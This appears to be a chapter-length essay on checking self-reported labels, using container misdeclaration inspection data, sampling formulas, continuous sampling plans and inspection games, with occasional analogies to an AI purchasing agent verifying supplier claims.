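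Most of these faults are not misdeclarations. ICHCA International's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes* breaks down the 2024 total: 4,373 containers had faulty placards or marks, 4,125 had badly stowed or secured cargo, 913 had documentation problems, 804 had packaging problems and 63 had structural defects. These add up to more than 8,850, presumably because some containers had several faults. Documentation problems affected about 1.2% of the containers inspected. This is the closest the government figures come to a misdeclaration rate, but it is a rough proxy because some documentation faults may be clerical gaps that leave the description true, and inspectors may record an undeclared hazard as a missing placard.

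| Inspections | Containers | Failed on any ground | Documents or misdeclaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cargo Bureau initiative, dangerous-goods imports | 158 | 69% | 7.6% |
| National Cargo Bureau initiative, dangerous-goods exports | 105 | 38% | 4.8% |
| National Cargo Bureau ordinary inspections | 32,387 | 7.9% | no breakdown |
| Seven governments, 2024 (ICHCA International) | 77,688 | 11.39% | 1.2% |

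In 2024, the share of inspected containers found to be faulty ranged from under 2% in Chile to 55% in the Netherlands. Differences in how careful shippers are probably don't explain the whole gap. TT Club suggests that the countries may differ in how they select containers, what they look for and which cargoes they handle. The types of fault also vary by country, which supports this. In South Korea, 91% of the faulty containers had placarding problems, while in Canada 74% had problems with stowage or securing.

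National rates differ so much that the combined rate depends heavily on which countries do the inspecting. If inspectors had opened 1,500 more containers in the Netherlands and 1,500 fewer in Chile, the 2024 rate would have been about one percentage point higher without any change in shippers' behavior. The fall from 2024 to 2025 was also about one point, and between those years Canada dropped out of the list of countries and Sweden joined it.

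The combined rate swung even more in earlier years, from 10.86% in 2021 to 7.84% in 2022 and back up to 11.00% in 2023, according to the World Shipping Council. With some 51,000 inspections in 2022, chance would move the rate by only about 0.2 points either way. Shippers probably didn't improve and then get worse again within two years, so changes in which containers inspectors opened are a more likely cause.

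### From inspected containers to all traffic

The Maritime Executive's headline *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* leaves out the word "inspected". Schuler warns against treating the inspection figure as a failure rate for containers in general.

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 containers are misdeclared, or 2%. A risk score flags 5,000 containers for inspection, including half of the misdeclared ones. Inspectors who open all the flagged containers and miss nothing will find 1,000 misdeclarations, a rate of 20%. The rate among flagged containers is the true rate multiplied by the share of misdeclared containers flagged, divided by the share of all containers flagged, which here is 2% × 0.5/0.05. The inspectors know that the score flagged 5% of all containers, but unless they also check some of the unflagged ones, they can't know that it flagged half of the misdeclared containers,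 and so can't work back from 20% to 2%.

Targeting inspections with a score based on the shipping papers can exaggerate careless errors and miss deliberate lies, because the score may catch clumsy descriptions but not a liar's bland ones. Targeting therefore doesn't always make the rate too high.

Inspecting many containers doesn't make the sample representative. The U.S. Coast Guard sets each port zone's annual target with a standard sample-size formula, and according to its manual, zones that meet the target can be 95% certain of a "representative cross section." But the formula assumes a random draw, and in the same manual the Coast Guard tells inspectors to consider violation history when they choose containers. It also tells them to inspect hazardous and general cargo in equal numbers, except where a zone handles only general cargo or so much of it that an equal split would hold up trade.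 Up to a tenth of the containers inspected can be empty.

TT Club argues that the worldwide rate of packing faults is probably far higher than the reported rate, because the seven countries are well regulated and mostly inspected exports. The Coast Guard's records also show more faults in imports than in exports. TT Club's argument is plausible, but targeting probably raises the reported rate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

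Even an exact misdeclaration rate for declared dangerous goods would not cover most containers. Suppose one container in ten is declared as dangerous. In 1,000 containers, the bureau's rate of 6.5% would mean six or seven misdeclared ones among the 100 declared as dangerous. If only 1% of the other 900 hid an undeclared hazard, that would add nine more. To estimate the total, inspectors would have to sample both groups at random, look far enough inside each container, and weight each group's rate by its share of the traffic. Lennard considers purely random inspection inefficient but told FreightWaves that there should be some random and some targeted checks. Random checks usually find fewer problems per container opened, but they give a rate that also applies to unopened containers, and less skewed data for training screening software.

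### Companies with trusted status

Customs agencies also choose what to inspect based on who is involved in the shipment. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a voluntary programme whose members can get fewer inspections in return for meeting security standards. CBP staff visit members to check their practices. Membership attests to a company's procedures but not to the contents of a particular container.

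*Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that 480 members of the programme, about 4% of the total, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That was about 1% of the 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain, although members accounted for more than 51% of US imports by value in 2023. On these figures, vetted companies look far safer than other companies.

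The comparison is misleading, though. Express delivery companies accounted for 81% of all incidents, and a seizure from one parcel counts as much as a seizure from a full container. CBP also inspects members less, and if inspectors open one group's cargo a fifth as often as another's, they will record about a fifth as many incidents for it even if both groups smuggle equally often. The members' log leaves out incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves, and it may count others twice. Recorded incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, around the time CBP began to log fentanyl ingredients and small trademark violations.

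Involvement in an incident doesn't show that a member lied, because CBP staff may log every member connected with a seizure before they work out who was to blame. Air and sea carriers are less than 1% of members but account for about 60% of recorded involvements, probably because they carry so much cargo for others. A carrier with drugs on board may have received a false declaration. Importers are closer to the goods, and only 49 of roughly 3,300 appear in the log. Nearly half of the members' incidents involved drugs, and GAO did not review the risk of fraud, so its audit can't show how often vetted companies misdeclare cargo.

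CBP's guidance calls for an analysis of every incident that involves a vetted member, but the audit found that staff carried out only 35 in five years, covering fewer than 2% of the incidents. CBP took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and that member was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. An AI agent that skips its checks for any tool on a "verified" list similarly depends on whoever maintains the list to follow up on incidents.

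## How many items to check

When the rate of false labels doesn't depend on how often inspectors check, basic probability gives the number of checks needed to find a false label or to estimate how common false labels are. This is true of most careless errors. A clerk who copies the wrong description, for example, makes the same mistakes whether inspectors open one container in a hundred or one in two. Shippers who lie may adjust to the inspection rate, so probability formulas alone can't predict what they will do.

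### From error rate to sample size

Suppose that a share *r* of declarations is false and an inspector checks *n* of them at random. The chance that all *n* are true is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false declaration is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. If 1% of declarations are false, 100 checks give a 63% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, 0.99^*n* has to fall to 5%, which takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 checks, or 299 when rounded up.

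This formula assumes there are far more declarations than checks. In a small lot, each true declaration the inspector checks raises the share of false ones among the rest, so fewer checks are enough. If *K* of *N* declarations are false, the chance that a sample of *n* misses them all is C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one false declaration in 100, the chance of finding it is *n*/100, so the inspector needs 95 checks for a 95% chance.

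*Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), published under the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant health, gives sample sizes for inspectors looking for pests, and the same arithmetic applies to false labels. To be 95% confident of finding at least one error when 1% of items are wrong, an inspector needs to check 258 items in a lot of 1,000 and 290 in a lot of 5,000. The number never exceeds 299, however large the lot.

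A rule such as "check 2% of everything" is therefore much more likely to detect a problem in a large lot than in a small one. According to *Risk Based Sampling*, from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), when 0.5% of the units in a lot have pests, a 2% sample has about a 10% chance of finding any in a lot of 1,000, 39% in a lot of 5,000 and 99% in a lot of 50,000. *Inspection efficiency*, from CEBRA, a biosecurity research centre at the University of Melbourne, warns that 2% samples of small Australian export consignments can fall short of the international standard.

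The sample also has to be random, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose that 5,000 containers come from 500 shippers with ten each, and that five careless shippers mislabel all of theirs. An inspector who opens 300 containers at random has a better than 95% chance of finding a false label. If the inspector instead opens all ten containers from each of 30 shippers, the chance is only 27%, because after the first container from a shipper, the other nine add little information. Checking only the items that are easiest to reach causes a similar problem. NAPPO's *Proceedings International Symposium for Risk-Based Sampling* (2017) describes a US simulation in which inspectors who checked only the boxes near the container door passed a high proportion of infested shipments when the pests were clustered.

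### What a clean sample shows

An inspector who finds no faults can use the same formula in reverse, as in the example of the 237 general-cargo containers. Setting (1 − *r*)^*n* equal to 5% gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean checks, the error rate is probably below 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided that *n* is above 30. The standard error is no use here because it is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same point about the usual confidence limits.

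If the true error rate were 3/*n*, a sample of *n* claims would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The chance that this supplier's rate is below 3/*n* also depends on how common bad suppliers are, so it may not be 95%. Suppose that 90% of suppliers get 4% of their claims wrong and the rest make no errors. A bad supplier passes 100 checks in a row only 1.7% of the time, but bad suppliers are so common that a supplier with 100 clean checks still has a 13% chance of being bad, even though the rule of three would put its error rate below 3%.

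### Checks that miss faults

So far we have assumed that a check catches every fault. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them (its sensitivity), the chance of finding a fault in a random item falls from *r* to *sr*, and the chance of finding at least one in *n* items becomes 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and a check that misses half the faults, 299 checks give a 78% chance of finding at least one instead of 95%, and it takes 598 checks to get back to 95%. The upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample becomes 3/(*sn*), so 300 clean checks with this sensitivity show only that the rate is probably below 2%.

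It is not unusual for inspectors to miss half the faults. In NAPPO's 2017 proceedings, Robert Griffin of the US Department of Agriculture writes that the few available studies put the sensitivity of plant inspections between about 20% and 80%. At 20%, an inspector would need nearly 1,500 checks to achieve what 299 perfect checks would. Inspectors rarely know their own sensitivity, but a carrier could estimate it by completely unloading some containers that have passed an ordinary inspection.

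Checking the same item again helps only if the misses are random. An inspector who overlooks half the faults through tiredness will catch three-quarters of all faults in two independent looks. But if half the faults are hidden behind the first row of cartons, a second look from the door will still miss them.

### One catastrophic container

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 containers on a ship are misdeclared. Inspectors who open 2% at random open 100 containers and find one misdeclared container on average, leaving 49 aboard. They have a 36% chance of finding none. Opening 290 containers gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one, but on average they find three and leave 47.

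The chance of catching any particular faulty container is the inspection rate times the sensitivity. If one of the 50 is going to start a fire, a 2% inspection that misses half the faults has a 1% chance of catching it. Even inspectors who never missed a fault would have to open 4,750 containers for a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling is much better at measuring a population and helping to correct it than at catching a single bad item. From three finds in 290, a carrier can estimate that roughly 0.2% to 3% of its declarations are false, and if two came through the same forwarder, it knows which forwarder to contact. The U.S. Coast Guard calls inspecting every container "neither necessary nor possible" and relies partly on outreach and enforcement after it finds a fault. Griffin advises against using inspection as the main defence against pests that are high-risk or hard to detect. The same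 advice applies to hidden batteries and self-heating charcoal. Where a single item could be disastrous, protection must come from measures that cover every item, such as packing rules or a firefighting system that works on undeclared cargo.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole lot

Checking a sample protects better when a failure leads to action on the whole lot. This is the idea behind acceptance sampling, which factories and armies have long used for deliveries. The buyer checks *n* items and accepts the lot if no more than *c* fail. Plant inspectors usually set *c* to zero for serious pests, although a buyer might tolerate one misspelt address in a batch of records.

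In one of NAPPO's examples, an inspector checks 48 units from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot only if all 48 pass. The inspector would accept a lot with 60 faulty units about 5% of the time, a lot with ten 61% of the time, and a lot with one 95% of the time.

If the buyer fully checks and corrects every rejected lot, the average share of faults that get through is at most 0.73% for this plan, according to NAPPO. The worst results come from lots with about 2% faulty, because cleaner lots have fewer faults to pass on and much worse ones are almost always rejected and corrected. This limit is an average over many lots, so an individual accepted lot can be worse. The limit also no longer holds if the seller resubmits rejected lots unchanged.

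The buyer has to decide what counts as a single lot. NAPPO allows an inspector to split one sample of 600 between two suppliers in the same consignment, taking 200 items from one and 400 from the other in proportion to their shares. But a fault in either supplier's goods must then count against both. To judge the suppliers separately with the same confidence, the inspector has to check 600 items from each.

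### Continuous sampling

Many declarations arrive one at a time, with no obvious lot to reject. In 1943, Harold Dodge devised a plan for this situation on factory production lines. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row have passed, then checks a random fraction *f* of the items that follow. After any failure, the inspector goes back to checking every item until *i* in a row pass again.

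If a buyer checks every claim until *i* = 50 in a row pass, then checks only *f* = 10%, and the supplier gets *r* = 1% of claims wrong, the full-checking stage lasts about 65 claims on average, because an early failure restarts the count. The supplier then sends about 1,000 more claims before a check finds an error, and the buyer checks about 100 of them. One full cycle therefore takes about 165 checks for 1,065 claims, or about 16%. The general formula for the share checked is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)^*i*). This share rises automatically as suppliers get worse, even if the buyer doesn't know *r*.

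The table shows results at three error rates, assuming the buyer corrects every error found. The right-hand columns repeat the calculation for checks that miss half the errors.

| True error rate | Share checked | Errors left, as a share of all claims | Share checked if checks miss half | Errors left if checks miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 23% | 3.5% |
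| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 59% | 7.0% |

If checks catch every error, the worst this plan can do at any steady error rate is about 2.2%. That limit no longer holds if checks miss half the errors, because bad suppliers qualify for the reduced rate more easily and stay on it longer, and even full checking lets half their errors through. Barnes, Hood and Giannini, in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, likewise found that design rules that assume perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk when detection is imperfect.

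Under this plan, the buyer is also slow to notice when a good supplier turns bad. At the reduced rate, each error has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so on average nine errors get through before the buyer finds one, whether they arrive in a day or over a year. If the checks miss half the errors they examine, the average is 19.

Later versions are more lenient. Under CSP-3, an inspector who finds a failure during sampling checks the next four items, and returns to full checking if any of them fails. If all four pass, sampling continues, but another failure within the next *k* sampled items also brings back full checking. This spares a careful supplier full checking after one mistake, but still catches a sudden run of errors. Mexico's inspection service uses CSP-3, and NAPPO reports that it cut inspection costs for low-risk importers by about half in 2013. One of NAPPO's worked plans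 requires 300 clean consignments and then checks 2%. At that rate, an average of 49 contaminated consignments would pass before inspectors found one.

Australia has run a continuous sampling scheme at its border since 2013. The Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* calls *i* the "census number" and *f* the "monitoring fraction", and gives 20% as an example of the fraction. Rossiter and Hester's *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives* reports that the scheme covered 21 categories of plant products by November 2016. NAPPO's proceedings report 11,608 fewer inspections of low-risk plant products in 2017, which saved importers more than A$1.05 million and the department over 5,500 hours. These figures don't measure how many pests got through, which would take random checks of goods that the scheme had released.

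The scheme also sets how often officials check importers' documents. DAFF's notice *Expansion of the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme CBIS* (2026) extended this to soap and some cosmetics in June 2026. Cosmetics qualify only if the customs broker states that less than 20% of their mass comes from animals, so a self-reported label helps determine how closely officials check the rest of the documents. A document check can find a missing or expired certificate, but it is unlikely to catch a well-written false one.

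### Checking more where errors do more harm

Green coffee was one of the Australian scheme's early products, although 66 of 2,827 consignments (2.3%) had failed inspection. That rate isn't especially low, but most of the beans were going to be roasted or otherwise processed, so a missed pest was unlikely to do much damage. The IPPC similarly suggests that inspectors may want higher confidence for plants people will put in the ground than for plants they will eat.

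If a false claim would cost *L* and a check costs *c*, checking saves *rsL* on average, so it is worthwhile when *rsL* is greater than *c*. Suppose that 2% of a supplier's claims are false (*r* = 0.02) and a $1 check catches every false claim (*s* = 1). If a wrong paper colour costs $10 to put right, the expected loss is 20 cents, so the buyer shouldn't check the colour. But the buyer should check every voltage if a wrong one would destroy a $500 machine, because the expected loss is then $10. By this reasoning, checking one voltage in ten makes sense only when there isn't enough capacity to check them all. Random checks of the paper colours can still be worth their cost because they help the buyer estimate *r*.

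In deciding how many items to check, the relevant harm is what would happen if the label were false. The U.S. Coast Guard's rule is to inspect hazardous and general cargo in equal numbers, so if one container in ten is declared hazardous, each of those is nine times as likely to be inspected as a container of general cargo. That makes sense for finding bad packing, but a container of undeclared batteries is in the general group. An AI agent would make the same mistake if it checked the tools labelled destructive and accepted the ones labelled read-only without checking them.

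Harm can depend on the number of false labels as well as their rate. On a ship with 20,000 containers, a sample of about 296 gives 95% confidence of detecting a 1% error rate, but 1% of that ship is 200 containers, compared with 50 on a ship with 5,000. To have the same chance of detecting 50 misdeclared containers on the larger ship, inspectors would need to open about 1,160, or 5.8% of the cargo. Opening 5.8% of the smaller ship's cargo gives the same chance of detecting 50 there. A flat percentage is therefore a reasonable rule when the total number of false labels is what matters, provided the percentage is high enough.

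Regulators don't always make this link to harm. *CBIS/CSP sensitivity* (2020), a report for the Australian department, found that officials had chosen the scheme's settings by simulating past inspection data, without considering how the rules related to biosecurity risk. The department now says it sets both numbers according to the risk of each type of import. In February 2026 its research bureau, ABARES, published *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, which gives methods for comparing the risks and costs of different plans.

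### A stream of supplier claims

An agent that buys electrical parts for a repair firm might read hundreds of suppliers' claims a week about stock, dimensions and voltage ratings. It should check every claim that it can verify for a fraction of a cent. It should sample only the claims that take a phone call, a test purchase or an engineer's time to verify.

The agent could keep a separate record for each supplier and type of claim, since a firm may be more careful about voltages than about delivery dates. It would check every claim from a new supplier at first, then one in ten after 50 passes in a row. It would always check claims that, if wrong, could cause a fire or an expensive breakdown, whatever the supplier's record. When a supplier changes its product range, the agent should restart the count, since reused labels may be out of date.

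A random number generator should pick the one in ten. IPPC warns that inspectors who pick samples arbitrarily can have biases they don't notice, and a language model asked to choose "at random" may have some too. The agent should keep its targeted checks out of the error-rate estimate, and record passes as well as failures. It also shouldn't rerun a failed check until it passes. IPPC forbids inspectors to repeat a sample in the hope of a different result, and the risk of this is greater for an agent whose checks are easy to repeat and don't always give the same answer.

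After a claim fails a check, the agent can go back through the supplier's earlier unchecked claims, which are still on file, and cancel any orders that haven't shipped. About nine of those claims are probably false. A port inspector usually can't go back in this way, because the containers that passed unopened have already sailed.

All of this depends on the sensitivity of the checks. An agent that verifies a voltage by reading the supplier's own website will pass almost everything, so its long run of clean results will be very weak evidence about the parts. The repair firm could measure the sensitivity by adding 50 claims it knows to be false to the ones the agent checks and counting how many the agent catches.

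## Deterring deliberate false declarations

To deter shippers who lie to save money, a carrier has to inspect often enough that lying stops paying.

### The rate at which lying stops paying

Suppose a lie saves the shipper *g* if nobody finds it. If an inspector finds it, the shipper loses the saving and pays a penalty *F*. With inspection rate *p* and sensitivity *s*, inspectors find the lie with probability *ps*, so lying earns the shipper (1 − *ps*)*g* − *psF* on average, compared with zero for telling the truth. The shipper therefore gains nothing on average by lying when *p* is at least *g* / (*s*(*g* + *F*)).

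If a lie saves $1,000 and the penalty is $15,000, the threshold inspection rate is 1,000/16,000, or 6.25%, when every inspection finds the lie, and 12.5% when only half of inspections do. A shipper who thinks only about money will lie on every container at any rate below the threshold. For example, if every inspection finds the lie, lying still earns $40 per container on average at a 6% inspection rate. In practice the savings differ between shippers, so raising the inspection rate deters them gradually, starting with those who have the least to gain.

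Container lines publish their penalties for misdeclared cargo. Maersk's *Customer advisory dangerous goods misdeclaration fee* (2025) sets a base fee of $5,000 per bill of lading, which can cover several containers, and $15,000 per container in China. The base fee has not risen for years, as Maersk's *Reinforcement of misdeclaration fees* (2022) gives the same $5,000 per booking. Hapag-Lloyd's *China penalty for dangerous goods misdeclaration* (2019) introduced a $15,000 charge per container, and ZIM's *Cargo Misdeclaration Policy Update* (2026) sets the same amount for dangerous goods and $5,000 for other cargo. TS Lines' *Regarding Misdeclaration and False Reporting of Cargo* (2025) sets a penalty of $100,000 per container, payable within three days.

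The table shows the inspection rate needed at each penalty if every inspection finds the lie and each bill of lading covers one container. If only half the inspections find the lie, the rates double.

| Penalty | Carrier | Rate needed if a lie saves $1,000 | Rate needed if a lie saves $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Maersk (base fee) | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| $15,000 | Hapag-Lloyd, ZIM, Maersk in China | 6.25% | 21.1% |
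| $100,000 | TS Lines | 1.0% | 3.8% |

The $4,000 column is based on an estimate that hazardous goods cost three times as much to ship as other goods, which Bangkok Post reported after the KMTC Hong Kong fire. If ordinary freight costs $2,000, a false description saves $4,000. The gain can be larger when a carrier refuses the cargo, as ONE does with used lithium batteries, because a shipper who declared it honestly would lose the profit on the whole sale. If that profit is $20,000, a $15,000 penalty deters lying only if inspectors catch at least 57% of false declarations. This supports the National Cargo Bureau's view that bans encourage false declarations.

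Government inspections alone are far below these rates. If 200,000 containers move each day, the low end of TT Club's estimate, the seven countries' 93,079 inspections in 2025 covered about one in 800. At that rate, deterring a lie worth $1,000 would take a penalty of about $800,000. The actual chance of detection is higher because other governments and the carriers also check, but a bland label such as "hand tools" lowers it.

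### When both sides choose at once

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but inspectors respond to incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs the carrier *c* and an undetected lie costs it *H* on average. An inspection always finds a lie if there is one, and prevents the loss. The carrier decides whether to inspect and the shipper decides whether to lie, each without seeing the other's choice. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

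| | Shipper tells the truth | Shipper lies |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier inspects | Carrier −*c*, shipper 0 | Carrier −*c*, shipper −*F* |
| Carrier doesn't inspect | Carrier 0, shipper 0 | Carrier −*H*, shipper +*g* |

If an inspection costs less than the harm it averts, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The shipper lies if the carrier never inspects, which makes inspection worthwhile, but tells the truth if the carrier always inspects, which makes inspection a waste of money. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both choose at random. The carrier inspects at the threshold rate, *g* / (*g* + *F*), which leaves the shipper indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The shipper lies at a rate *q* = *c*/*H*, which leaves the carrier indifferent between paying *c* for an inspection and risking an average loss of *qH*. Among many shippers,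 *q* is the share who lie, so individual shippers need not choose at random.

The rate of false declarations in this game, *q* = *c*/*H*, doesn't depend on the penalty. If an inspection costs $500 and an undetected lie costs $50,000, 1% of declarations are false whether the penalty is $15,000 or $100,000. The higher penalty lets the carrier cut inspections from 6.25% of containers to about 1%, which exactly cancels the extra deterrence. The carrier's total cost also stays at about $500 per container. With the lower penalty it spends about $31 on inspections and loses about $469 to undetected lies, and with the higher one it spends $5 and loses $495. Cheaper inspections do reduce lying, since halving *c* halves *q*.

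This result depends on someone other than the inspector receiving the penalty. Container lines collect the penalties themselves, so a carrier that finds a lie gains *F* as well as averting *H*, and the equilibrium rate of lying becomes *c* / (*H* + *F*). In the example, that is 0.77% with a $15,000 penalty and 0.33% with a $100,000 penalty, as long as the shipper pays. Lying becomes more common if the carrier bears only part of the harm. A ship fire also destroys other customers' cargo and endangers the crew, and insurers pay for much of the damage. If only half the loss falls on the carrier, it has half the reason to inspect, and the rate of lying doubles.

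### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The carrier does much better if it can announce an inspection rate and stick to it. If it commits to 6.5%, each lie loses the shipper $40 on average, so the shipper tells the truth. The carrier then pays $32.50 per container for inspections, instead of $500 for inspections and harm together. A higher penalty also becomes useful. With a penalty of $100,000, an inspection rate of 1% is enough to deter lying, and the carrier's cost falls to $5 per container.

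Game theorists first studied these problems for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966), the inspector announces the odds of an inspection in advance. The other side can't reply with its own announcement, because it has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. A shipper who signs a declaration is in the same position. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

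Dresher's inspector had a limited budget, which matters when the other side can count the inspections. Suppose a shipper sends one container on each of two days and would lie about at most one of them, while an inspector can open only one. If the shipper would lose as much from a failed lie as it would gain from a successful one, the formula for such games in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a one-in-three chance of inspecting on the first day. The chance is below one half because opening the first container leaves the shipper free to lie about the second, while waiting guarantees that the second is inspected. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to these odds, the shipper behaves as long as an inspection remains and lies once the budget has run out. An AI agent that can make only ten checks a day should therefore avoid revealing when it has used the tenth.

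If the announced rate works, every inspection costs $500 and finds nothing, so a manager looking for savings will always be tempted to break the carrier's promise and inspect less. Shippers who expect the carrier to give in will go on lying. However, *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that an inspector who plans far ahead and faces a changing population of imperfectly rational offenders does as well as one who can make a binding promise. Such an inspector has a reason to keep checking even when today's shippers are honest, because a lapse would lead to more lies later. A carrier that expects to be in business for decades may fit this description better than a manager with a quarterly budget.

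A promise of random inspection is particularly hard to make credible, because shippers can't tell whether the carrier skipped a check or the container wasn't randomly selected. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal who tells an agent what to do and can pay to verify the agent's report. With full commitment, the best scheme checks some reports at random. With limited commitment, the principal's preferred equilibrium uses only deterministic inspection. A carrier could make its random rule easier to trust by using public lottery numbers to choose containers and publishing which ones it opened.

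Whether commitment helps also depends on what it is compared with. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a player who can commit to random choices does at least as well as when both sides choose at once. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) finds that an enforcer doesn't always do better by committing than by letting the offender move first and matching its effort to the violations it observes. Letting the offender move first suits an authority that can see violations, such as illegal parking, better than a carrier that sees only sealed boxes.

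### Scores that people can manipulate

Decision-makers often feed self-reported labels into a scoring rule along with other facts. Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people alter those inputs to get a better score. If the inputs can't be checked, the usual remedy is to give less weight to the ones that are easy to fake, which penalises honest people whom those inputs would have helped.

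*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) adds audits. In its model, an agency scores applicants on facts it already knows and facts they report, and helps everyone who scores above a threshold. It can audit a limited number of applicants. Anyone whose report fails an audit gets no help and pays a fine. If the help is worth 1 and the fine is *F*, the expected gain from lying at an audit rate of *a* is 1 − (1 + *F*)*a*. This reaches zero at *a* = 1/(1 + *F*), the same audit rate as for the shipper.

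Researchers have proved that, without audits, a fixed scoring rule can remove the incentive to lie only if it ignores the self-reported facts. Basil Hosmer's proposal that MCP clients ignore all hints from untrusted servers would do this, but it would also discard true hints. Audits are a way to keep them.

When audits are possible, the best policy under a threshold is for the agency to audit every report that must be false, audit none that must be true, and choose at random, with equal chances, among the suspicious ones. A report is suspicious if it earns the applicant help and the truth might not have. Equal chances are best because every successful lie is worth the same in this model. If a carrier inspected 10% of containers labelled "hand tools" and 2% of those labelled "furniture", a shipper hiding batteries would write "furniture", and the carrier could do better by moving some inspections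 from tools to furniture.

This is an argument against relying only on targeted inspection, since a risk score that marks some descriptions as safe shows liars what to write. But Estornell and colleagues assume that people can tell any lie without effort or expense, while a shipper of heavy batteries may find it hard to pass them off as pillows. They also aim to make the largest incentive to lie as small as possible, but a carrier that wants to find the batteries already in its yard has good reason to look first where it expects them.

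Scarce resources make the problem harder. When only the *k* highest scorers get help, finding the best audit policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Auditing the winners at random can still deter false declarations. If ten people win housing and the agency audits two, each faces a 20% chance of an audit, and a fine worth four times the housing makes honesty the best choice.

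Even when the best policy is easy to carry out, it can be hard to calculate whether it deters lying. The audits come from a shared budget, so one applicant's chance of an audit depends on how many others look suspicious. Suppose there are two applicants, one audit, and a fine worth a quarter of the help. To deter lying, the policy must give a liar at least an 80% chance of being audited. That chance is 50% if the other applicant also looks suspicious and 100% otherwise, so the policy works only if the other applicant looks suspicious no more than 40% of the time. To check this, the agency has to count the combinations of facts that would make an applicant suspicious, and 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations. Estornell and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard, a class of counting problems thought to be harder than NP-hard ones, with as few as two applicants.

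This may matter less in practice, because the agency can simulate thousands of random applicants and estimate the incentive to lie with a small margin of error, provided it can work out the lowest-scoring truth that could be behind any given report. For common scoring rules, such as logistic regression, it can often calculate the answer directly.

### Audits as a price on faking

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the decision-maker set a separate audit rate for each input that people can fake. Their example is a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can raise their income or exaggerate it, they can earn the credential but can't forge it, and they can lie about their assets. A rejected applicant needs one more point. A loan is worth 1 to the applicant and a detected fake leaves the applicant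 at −1, so an audit that catches a fake with probability *p* lowers the expected payoff from faking by 2*p*.

| Way to gain the point | Cost without audits | Cost at 5% detection | Cost at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With a 5% chance of detection, lying about assets is still the applicant's cheapest option, at half the cost of earning the credential. Raising the chance to 40% makes the credential the cheapest option, so the same applicant earns it instead.

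A detection rate of 20%, rather than 40%, is enough to make faking assets unprofitable, because faking them saves the applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential. For income, 15% is enough. But the lender has to cover both inputs, because if it audits only assets, the applicant exaggerates income instead, at a cost of 0.3. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which combinations of inputs to cover is NP-hard when there are many inputs and a fixed number of audits.

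A buyer's agent has a similar problem with suppliers. If it verifies delivery dates but never voltages, a supplier who wants to look better will exaggerate the voltages. Some suppliers may be unable to afford real improvements. Audits then drive them away instead of improving their products, but this still protects the buyer.

### Accusing honest people

Audits can also wrongly blame honest shippers, for example when an inspector misreads a test or attributes a forwarder's mistake to the shipper. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when such errors are possible, more auditing isn't always better.

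Suppose that 500 of 1,000 loan applicants are qualified and that one in ten audits of qualified applicants ends in a false accusation. The other 500 can't qualify honestly, so with the payoffs above, they gain by faking assets until the audit rate reaches 40%. At 39%, all 500 lie and 305 get a loan. At 40%, they stop lying, and the lender wrongly turns away 20 honest applicants. Raising the rate to 80% prevents no more lies but increases the number wrongly turned away to 40. The best rate in this model is the lowest one that makes faking unprofitable. Auditing far above that rate makes honest people stop applying if false accusations are common enough.

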